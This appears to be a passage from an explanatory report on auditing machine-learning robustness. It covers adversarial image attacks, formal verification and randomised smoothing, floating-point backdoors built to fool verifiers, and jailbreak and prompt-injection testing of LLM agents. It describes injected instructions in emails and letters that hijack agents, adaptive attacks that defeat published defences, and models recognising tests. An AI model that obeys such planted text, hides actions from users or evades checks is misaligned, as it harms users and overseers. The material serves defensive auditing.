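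The classifier fails even when the attacker has no access to its weights. The score-based attack stays within the clinic's budget and changes the classification of 88 of the 400 photographs, or 22%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 18% to 26%, so sampling error doesn't explain the failure. The transfer attack changes 32%, which is the best estimate of what a determined clinic could achieve. All the attacks together change 75%, but the auditor should report that figure separately because it applies to an attacker who has stolen the model file.

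Stronger attacks can only lower the robust accuracy measured this way, so 15% is an upper limit on the true figure. Certified accuracy, which is proved mathematically, gives a lower limit.

### Adversarial training and its price

The main defence that has survived this kind of testing is adversarial training. Ordinary training minimises the loss on the photographs as they are, while adversarial training minimises it on the worst permitted version of each:

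min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over permitted *δ* of L(θ, *xᵢ* + *δ*, *yᵢ*) )

The training program runs a short PGD attack on every photograph, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the altered version correctly. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The best results also require far more images than most companies have. The leading CIFAR-10 model was trained on 300 million synthetic images, and it would be hard to produce that many pictures of moles with trustworthy diagnoses.

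The larger drawback is lower accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. A loss of 8.5 points would mean 85 more wrong answers per 1,000 photographs. If the lesion company accepted such a loss to stop a few dishonest clinics, patients at honest clinics would have more missed cancers and needless operations. Checks outside the model, such as an insurer asking for a biopsy report, might stop the same fraud with less harm to patients.

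A classifier's robust accuracy can improve without lowering its ordinary accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained a network to match features from an image generator, which modestly raised both its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, from 74.40% to 76.30%, and its robust accuracy, from 54.34% to 56.42%.

Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kinds of changes used in training. The network with 56.42% robust accuracy was trained on per-pixel changes of up to 4/255, which can add up to a total distance of about 6. Its accuracy was only 47.64% against changes that were limited to a total distance of 2 but could be concentrated on fewer pixels.

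A robust model may still classify unfamiliar images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Another 17 robust models that were not used to generate the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

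A 5% pass criterion may be stricter than any current defence can meet. Every model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list loses at least 12 points to attack at a limit of 8/255, though the figures don't carry over directly because a network with two classes has an easier task than one with ten. The company should know about this risk before it signs the contract, while it can still choose a smaller limit or rely on checks outside the model.

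### AI agents that write attacks

The 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" now looks too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the code of 51 published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it wrote a program that altered 1,000 images within a fixed limit and reduced the defence's accuracy to below half its original level.

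They split the job into four steps: run the defended model, make its gradient computable, try a single gradient step, and extend this to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first step for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, or about 21%. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When an agent met a masked gradient at the last step, it never managed to repair it.

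In the final version of the paper, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and a group of agents combined broke 37%. The group broke 87% of the simplified defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the simplified defences as Opus 4 (75% against 79%) but only 13% of the published ones, so success on simplified defences is a poor guide to an agent's value in an audit. In 2026, *Claudini* described agents that started with 30 or more existing attacks on language models and invented stronger ones.

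These image results come from models that are more than a year old, so current agents will probably do better. An agent can try many attacks cheaply, and any adversarial example it finds is easy to check. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence that the classifier is robust, because in the 2025 tests agents missed most of the weaknesses that human experts would have looked for.

### Whether real attackers use gradients

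Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) object that real attackers seldom compute gradients. When they investigated the commercial phishing detector described earlier, they found that attackers had evaded it by cropping, masking or blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues give similar cases from ID.me, which verifies identities for US benefit agencies. In the second half of 2020, the company recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else. According to prosecutors, one man later wore wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million fraud. An auditor who spends weeks on PGD may therefore be testing for an attack that the company will never face.

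People usually defend worst-case testing on the grounds that it also covers weaker attacks. If no permitted change to a photograph can fool the classifier, an attacker limited to those changes will fail whether they use gradients, queries or guesswork. One thorough search can therefore replace many separate tests of weaker attackers.

The reply is sound only for changes inside the perturbation set, and only if the search came close to the worst case. Cropping or blurring a photograph changes many pixel values by far more than 8, so even a perfect score against PGD would not show whether the classifier withstands the methods in the phishing study. The auditor should test those methods directly. For the lesion classifier, the auditor could make 100 versions of each photograph with different crops, blurs and brightness settings, and ask a dermatologist to discard any that hide the diagnosis.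 The classifier would count as fooled on a photograph if any remaining version changed the label.

Attackers may also change their methods as gradient attacks get cheaper. The agents in *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, although they had the model weights. A clinic with a good copy of the lesion classifier could run the same kind of agent on that copy for a small fraction of the €300 an insurer pays for removing one mole.

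## What formal verification can prove about a neural network

An attack searches for one change that makes the network fail. Formal verification tries to prove that no permitted change can. The problem, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states it, involves a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unacceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that

*f*(*x*) is not in *S*, for every *x* in *X*

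For the lesion classifier, *X* might contain every version of one benign photograph with each pixel value changed by at most 8, and *S* might contain every pair of logits in which "malignant" scores higher. The number of such images can have about 185,000 digits, so the verifier has to analyze them together instead of testing each one.

A verifier may find a proof, find a counterexample, or give up. A sound verifier never reports a false claim as proved, so a program that reports "proved" after trying a million inputs without seeing a failure is not sound. A complete verifier proves every true claim, given enough time. Soundness matters more in an audit, because a verifier that gives up only wastes computing time, while a false proof misleads a hospital that relies on the audit.

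Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier proves correct classification under every allowed change. In the hypothetical audit, 60 of the 400 benign photographs were still classified correctly after every attack. If a verifier found proofs for 12 of those 60 and reached no result for the rest, certified accuracy would be 3%, and the true robust accuracy would lie between 3% and 15%.

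### A network small enough to check by hand

Engineers call the step that replaces negative numbers with zero a ReLU, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Take a network with one input, two neurons and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Suppose the claim is that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* lies between −1 and 1. The claim is true because one of the two terms is always zero and the other equals the absolute value of *x*.

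A verifier might start with interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, then so does −*x*. Each ReLU therefore gives something between 0 and 1, and their sum *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because interval arithmetic doesn't account for both neurons having the same input. For *y* to reach 2, *x* would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

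This layer-by-layer method is called bound propagation. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains why a loose bound is still safe to use. The calculated range contains every output the network can produce, so if the whole range satisfies the claim, the network does too. Interval arithmetic would prove that *y* never exceeds 3, but it would return "unknown" for the claim about 1.

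Splitting the problem at zero settles it:

- If *x* lies between −1 and 0, the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1.
- If *x* lies between 0 and 1, the first gives at most 1 and the second gives 0, so *y* ≤ 1.

Both cases together cover every permitted input, so the proof is complete.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(*x*) always lies between *x*/2 and *x*/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−*x*) lies between −*x*/2 and −*x*/2 + 1/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, the terms in *x* cancel, leaving 0 ≤ *y* ≤ 1. The sloping lines preserve the link to the shared input, which plain ranges lose. They fit less well in a deep network, because a straight line can't follow the bends in the true output, and the looseness in one layer's bounds carries into the next.

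### Why the cases multiply

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier propagates bounds, and if they are too loose, it picks a neuron, splits the problem into cases where the neuron is on or off, and tries again on each. Tight bounds can settle a case without further splitting. They can also show that some neurons never switch anywhere in *X*, so the verifier doesn't need to split on them.

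Each neuron that remains undecided can double the number of cases to check, so *n* of them may produce 2ⁿ cases. Fifty undecided neurons allow about 1.1 quadrillion cases, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second. A larger set of permitted changes leaves more neurons undecided, so a limit of 8 on the change to each pixel value is usually much harder to verify than a limit of 1.

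*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. A logic puzzle can be written as a network whose output crosses a threshold only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

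This result concerns the worst case, and practical tools often do far better. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' verifier, extends a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows some neurons to have values that no ReLU could produce, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when repair isn't enough. Reluplex proved properties of networks with 300 hidden neurons from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, while earlier tools had handled only 10 to 20.

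That system, ACAS Xu, suits verification unusually well. It has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and engineers can write down what it must do. For example, the network must always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and must never report it if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

A time-out is not evidence that a network is unsafe. Researchers at George Mason University wrote a program called ReluSplitter that makes a network harder to verify by giving it more undecided neurons, while keeping the function it computes exactly the same. A company could do this to its own model before an audit, so the contract should specify which version the verifier will receive.

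### What the tools managed in 2026

The yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, is the best measure of progress. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 round. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a claim and a time limit. The time limits within each benchmark were supposed to total no more than six hours. The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost.

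A proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, giving up earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. A tool called NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 problems in the text benchmark but scored zero there because the organisers rejected 86 of its other answers.

α,β-CROWN, which combines sloping-line bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, won in 2026. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and had one answer rejected. Vibecheck came a close second, with 3,108 problems solved and no answers rejected. Its two developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists eight teams and 16 main benchmarks for that year.

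Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of under two minutes per problem, proving 139 claims and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that propagates bounds but never splits, proved only 54 of the 139.

Many of the networks tested are tiny, so the high overall score does not mean that tools can verify 94% of the networks in use. The aircraft networks have about 13,000 parameters (weights and similar learned numbers) and the text classifiers about 4,000. The largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million, more than five times as many as a ResNet-50, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about it. But some of those claims allow only one pixel to change, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. On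 a benchmark of road-sign classifiers that round their weights to +1 or −1, no tool proved any claims, although the winner found counterexamples to 36 of 45.

ACT's result on a benchmark of vision transformers deserves suspicion. The tool reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN managed 123. ACT came tenth overall and had ten answers rejected on other benchmarks. The organisers penalise a false proof only when another tool produces a counterexample, and the people who set this benchmark had already removed the images on which PGD attacks succeeded. ACT's 200 proofs may all be real, but the competition couldn't have shown otherwise. SoundnessBench, a separate benchmark in the competition, addresses this problem by planting counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss.

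### Certified accuracy on ordinary images

Networks trained without verification in mind usually give loose bounds. Certified training makes proofs easier by penalising loose bounds as well as wrong answers. Kaulen contributed six networks trained this way to the 2026 competition and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Test and largest change per value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time-outs |
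|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At 8/255, the better CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is less than half the RobustBench leader's robust accuracy, though only the leader's figure can fall if someone invents a better attack. The certified network's ordinary accuracy is also about 36 points lower, though the leader's extra training images may explain part of that difference. Few hospitals would accept a cancer classifier that lost even close to that much accuracy.

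Time-outs can also make a network look less robust than it is. For the wide network at 2/255, the verifier proved robustness on 60.28% of images and timed out on 14.33%, so the network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher, but its true robust accuracy can be at most 72.62%, so these figures don't establish which network is more robust. An audit report should therefore give the share of time-outs next to the certified accuracy.

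Kaulen chose 60 problems from these runs for the competition, including more slow ones than a random sample would. The winner settled 38.

### Faster proofs for larger networks

Some methods avoid splitting altogether. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes one that needs only a limit on how fast the logits can change. Let *m* be the gap between the highest logit and a rival. If moving the input by a total distance *d* can never change that gap by more than *L* × *d*, then the label is safe for all changes up to a total distance ε whenever

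*m* > *L* · ε

for every rival class. The altered melanoma photograph aside, the original had logits 1.5 apart. If *L* were 3, this check would prove the label for every total distance below 0.5.

The check takes milliseconds, but *L* has to hold for every possible input. In ordinary networks, *L* is so large that the check proves almost nothing, so engineers have to build and train the network to keep *L* small. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with billions of parameters and reports certified accuracy on ImageNet 8% higher than earlier work of the same kind at a total distance of 1.

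Randomised smoothing is another approach, and it works with any classifier. The service makes many copies of a photograph, adds fresh noise to every pixel value in each, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small adversarial change to the photograph shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so if nearly all of them received the same label before, most still will.

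Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how large a shift is safe. Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. The vote can't change for any alteration with a total distance below

*R* = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With two classes, this simplifies to *R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*A).

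The proof uses the least favourable classifier that would still produce the observed votes. This classifier divides the images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the photograph a distance *d* towards that boundary lowers the winning probability from *p*A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − *d*/σ). The label keeps its majority until this probability falls to one half, at *d* = *R*. No other classifier with the same votes can do worse, so the formula holds whatever the network's weights are.

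Nobody can calculate *p*A exactly for a neural network, so the auditor estimates it from votes. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and all 100,000 noisy copies of a photograph come back "benign". The true probability could still be slightly below 1. If it were *p*, the chance of 100,000 unanimous votes would be *p*¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and this falls to 0.1% when

*p* = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

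That is 3.81 standard deviations, so the radius is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9, with 99.9% confidence. Ten times as many unanimous votes would raise the radius only to about 2.2. If 1,000 of the 100,000 votes went to "malignant" instead, the radius would drop to about 1.1.

A radius of 1.9 gives little protection against the fraudulent clinic. Changing all 150,528 values in a photograph by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale gives a total distance of 1.5, which the certificate covers. Changing them all by 2 gives 3.0, which already exceeds the radius, and the threat model allows changes of 8.

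The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, the smoothed networks that Cohen and colleagues trained had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 19% at 2. Newer methods have improved on these results, but the trade-off remains, because noise heavy enough to hide an attacker's changes may also hide details the network needs, such as the edge of a mole.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed version of the network, so a company that sells single answers from the original network would have to run the vote for every customer to use the certificate. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph on a 2018 graphics card. Giving an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but 12% of the time the vote was too close to give an answer. An attacker can also push a photograph towards a tied vote, which can stop the service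 from giving a label but doesn't produce a wrong one.

### Proofs about one network and products that run another

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed how an attacker could exploit the difference. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, but 0 in 32-bit, because the added 1 is lost to rounding. An attacker can therefore use a neuron that calculates this sum to detect which format the computer uses.

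Szász and colleagues hid such a neuron, connected to a backdoor, in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network got 98.11% of digits right in one format and 0.11% in the other. Another version reacted to the order in which the computer added numbers. On one GPU setup, it got 0.11% right when given images one at a time and 98.11% when given batches of ten.

They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor triggered by number format and the hardest of three backdoors triggered by the order of addition, though the latter never activated in any environment they tried. The verifiers found the easiest of the three because their bounds happened to be wide enough to include its effect.

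These networks were built to deceive, and an honest company is unlikely to produce one by accident. Results from ordinary networks are more reassuring. Murray looked for errors in a certifier that uses exact arithmetic and whose code has been mathematically proven correct. On three normally trained networks, false certificates existed only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard limits, a search found no certified test image whose classification could be altered by a permitted change.

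Murray then altered the weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect afterwards. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic but causes large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. The altered digit network still got 98.33% right, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

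Murray's remedy is to require a larger gap between the logits:

*m* > *L* · ε + (the most that rounding could change the gap)

The new check rejected every false certificate found in the earlier searches. On the ordinary digit network, it lowered the share of certified images only slightly, from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though measuring the network's rounding errors in advance raised it to 32.95%. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified nothing. It also covers only fairly simple networks, and the program that applies the machine-checked theory is unverified Python.

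Many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic. An auditor who uses one should ask the company to commit to one deployment setup, including the order of operations, and should also run the strongest attacks on that setup. Szász and colleagues expect that practical soundness will need strong assumptions of this kind, because checking every possible order of addition would probably take too much computation.

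Rounding also made the competition harder to judge. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the input limits. One tool could correctly prove that no change up to 8/255 flips a label, while another earned points for a change just above 8/255 that did. Since 2026, the altered input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with fixed software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a rival's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their own reference run also rounds, so the rule makes results in borderline cases repeatable but doesn't establish which tool is right.

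### How far proofs reach into language models

Language models and many newer image models use the transformer architecture, which multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. These products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The two vision transformers in the competition have two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Their designers deliberately kept them small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the benchmark tests them only at a perturbation size of 1/255.

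The competition's text benchmark verifies a small classifier, not a language model. A separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the classifier, a network with 128 hidden neurons, sorts the embeddings into two classes. One version detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. To make a problem, the benchmark's designers rewrote a sentence in several ways and found the smallest box containing the resulting embeddings. The verifier then had to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

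The two best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. A proof applies only inside the box, and a rewording that nobody thought of may lie outside it.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 samples, it certifies that changing the embeddings by up to 0.002 does not change the model's most likely next token. The calculation relies on a safety factor of 2, chosen because it removed the false certificates seen in testing, so the result is good evidence rather than a proof. It also covers only one token, while a harmful reply may be hundreds of tokens long.

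### Choosing what to prove

Even with better tools, the auditor would still have to decide what to prove. In the aircraft system, "never report clear of conflict when a collision is near" can be written as a few inequalities about distance, angle and speed. The lesion classifier has no such rule for melanoma. The usual substitute is to prove that small changes to a photograph with a known diagnosis don't change the label, but this leaves out patients whose moles look unlike any in the test set.

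Each of the 12 proofs in the invented audit is certain for its own photograph, assuming that the verifier is sound and the product does the same arithmetic. For other photographs, the certified accuracy of 3% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 5.2%. For a new patient, the verifier can prove that small changes won't alter the answer, but not that the answer is right.

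Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One competition benchmark uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier checks the classifier on everything this generator can produce within a limit. Several tools solved all 72 problems. However, the relevance of the proofs depends on the generator, whose weights also need testing. Another benchmark covers camera movements in a room, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

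Customers usually want a chatbot to meet a standard something like "no harmful answer". To prove that it does, a verifier would need a precise set of inputs, covering every conversation a user might start, and a precise set of harmful outputs. Nobody has written down either. A company could use another model to judge which answers are harmful, but a proof would then show only that the judge model would classify the chatbot's answers as harmless, and the judge's weights would contain mistakes of their own.

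## Testing language models and agents with adversarial text

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer, so an auditor has to attack it and count how often it gives one. Suppose the lesion company has turned its chat assistant into an agent that can read a clinic's email, look up results and send messages. A user might try a jailbreak, which means getting a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. An outsider might try prompt injection by planting instructions in text the model will process, so that it acts against its user's wishes. For example, a referral letter could include an instruction to forward other patients' results to a stranger. The clinic's receptionist may never notice it, and the attacker doesn't need an account with the company.

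### Why the image tests don't carry over

An auditor can limit changes to a photograph to 8 steps per pixel value, but there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while translating it into Finnish changes every word and keeps the meaning. The attacker also has no original text to stay close to and can submit anything that works. The auditor therefore can't report robust accuracy at a stated limit, and has to describe which text the attacker controls, what they see of the response, and how many attempts they can make.

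Gradients are also less useful for attacking text than images, because an attacker can nudge a pixel value from 120 to 121 but has to replace a token with a different one. A gradient attack on text calculates a direction among the embeddings, then picks a real token nearby, where the loss may be quite different. One well-known attack of this kind takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune just 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues.

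It is also harder to tell whether an attack has worked. A biopsy can show that the lesion classifier is wrong, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful takes judgment, and a large test produces more replies than people can read. Auditors usually use a judge, which is a classifier or another language model that labels each reply. With agents, they can often check a fact instead, such as whether the assistant sent the email.

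### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues examined how far published tests of language model defences can be trusted. For most of the 12 defences they chose, the original tests had found attack success rates near zero. Those tests typically reused a fixed list of known attacks or used a generic attack program on a small budget.

The new attacks were adaptive, and the automated ones all followed the same loop. The program proposes a batch of texts, scores the defended system's responses, and uses the most promising texts to produce the next batch. Nasr and colleagues used three families of automated attack. One follows gradients. Another uses reinforcement learning, which updates the weights of an attacking model so that it writes successful texts more often. The third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts. They picked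 the attacks most likely to work on each defence instead of running all three on every defence.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more against all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
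| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on the fixed set in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work with tools such as email and calendars. The search raised this to 96%. The search also succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, a model with no added defence, although an auditor who ran only AgentDojo's standard attacks in the study's sample would have reported 0%.

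The results depend on the underlying model as well as the defence. The filter results in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% to 81% of the time against the seven defences tried. The attacker also had unusually good feedback, because the search received each filter's confidence score. Someone who emails a malicious letter to a clinic wouldn't see that score, although they might be able to buy the same filter and practise on it.

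PIGuard, the most resistant filter, made the agent much less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. An audit should report both attack resistance and task completion, because an agent that refuses ordinary tasks is also harder to hijack.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote prompt injections, watched the agent's actions and revised their texts, and together they beat all 40 challenges, which were based on AgentDojo.

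The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios, each a particular combination of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and people collectively succeeded in 100%. This comparison favours the people, because the search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, while a scenario counted as a human success if anyone had beaten it. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is good evidence that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, but weak evidence that hiring one expert is better than running a program. Automated attackers have also improved since 2025, as the agents in *Claudini* showed, so an auditor should use both human and automated attackers.

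The contest also shows why a report must state whether its success rate is per attempt or per target. Only 0.4% of submissions beat MELON when it protected Gemini 2.5 Pro with the model's reasoning mode on. This per-attempt rate makes the defence look strong, but it failed when measured per target, because an attacker needs only one success.

### Results from 2026

Later results confirm that models remain vulnerable but suggest that the best have become much harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one case, the attacker used a marketing email to tell the agent to mark an urgent message about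 a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the percentages are averages over attempts by beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could do considerably better than 0.5%.

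AI companies now publish similar figures in system cards, the reports they release with new models. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If all targets had been equally vulnerable, with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, about 99% would have been broken within 25 attempts, so some targets must be far harder to break than others.

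The figures for Claude Opus 5 are lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the 464-person contest. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone and never when two safeguards were on, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. The headline is too optimistic, because even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers who study the safeguards will choose attacks designed to get past them.

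Testers can also measure how long it takes to break a model. The UK government reported in December 2025 that its AI Security Institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, but that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. Resistance to jailbreaks can also fall in newer versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which says the company adjusted what the models refuse after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". Models may also recognise a test, as the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that this can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it is in real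 use.

### When the judge's errors outnumber the successes

As models improve, errors by the automatic judge matter more. Suppose an auditor makes 10,000 jailbreak attempts on the lesion company's assistant and 50 of them, or 0.5%, really succeed. The judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies:

- Of the 50 successes, it flags 45.
- Of the 9,950 failures, it flags 199.

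The judge flags 244 replies, so the auditor would report a success rate of 2.44%, almost five times the true rate. Fewer than one in five of the flagged replies are harmful.

The judge's errors can also hide an improvement. If the company cuts the true rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, the reported rate falls only from 2.44% to about 2.09%. The errors distort the results more when the auditor counts broken requests instead of individual replies. If the auditor makes 100 attempts at each forbidden request and calls the request "broken" when the judge flags any reply, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on about 87% of requests, because 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

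An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0244 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is the true success rate. But when successes are rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the auditor believed the false alarm rate was 2.4% instead of 2%, the formula would give a success rate of about 0.05%.

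It is safer to have people read all 244 flagged replies, which takes perhaps a day. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the five successes that the judge missed. Reading a random 300 of the unflagged replies would hardly help. If people found no harmful replies in that sample, the auditor could conclude only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged replies were harmful, and 1% is twice the success rate in question. The auditor needs to measure the judge's detection rate separately, on replies that people have confirmed as harmful.

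A false alarm rate of 2% is optimistic for some judges. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared several judges' verdicts on 100 replies with the majority view of three experts. A rule-based judge wrongly flagged 23% of harmless replies, and another judge missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 replies. The judges performed close to chance. Given one harmful and one harmless reply from Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge would score the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack makes thousands of attempts per request, so it has many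 chances to trigger a false alarm.

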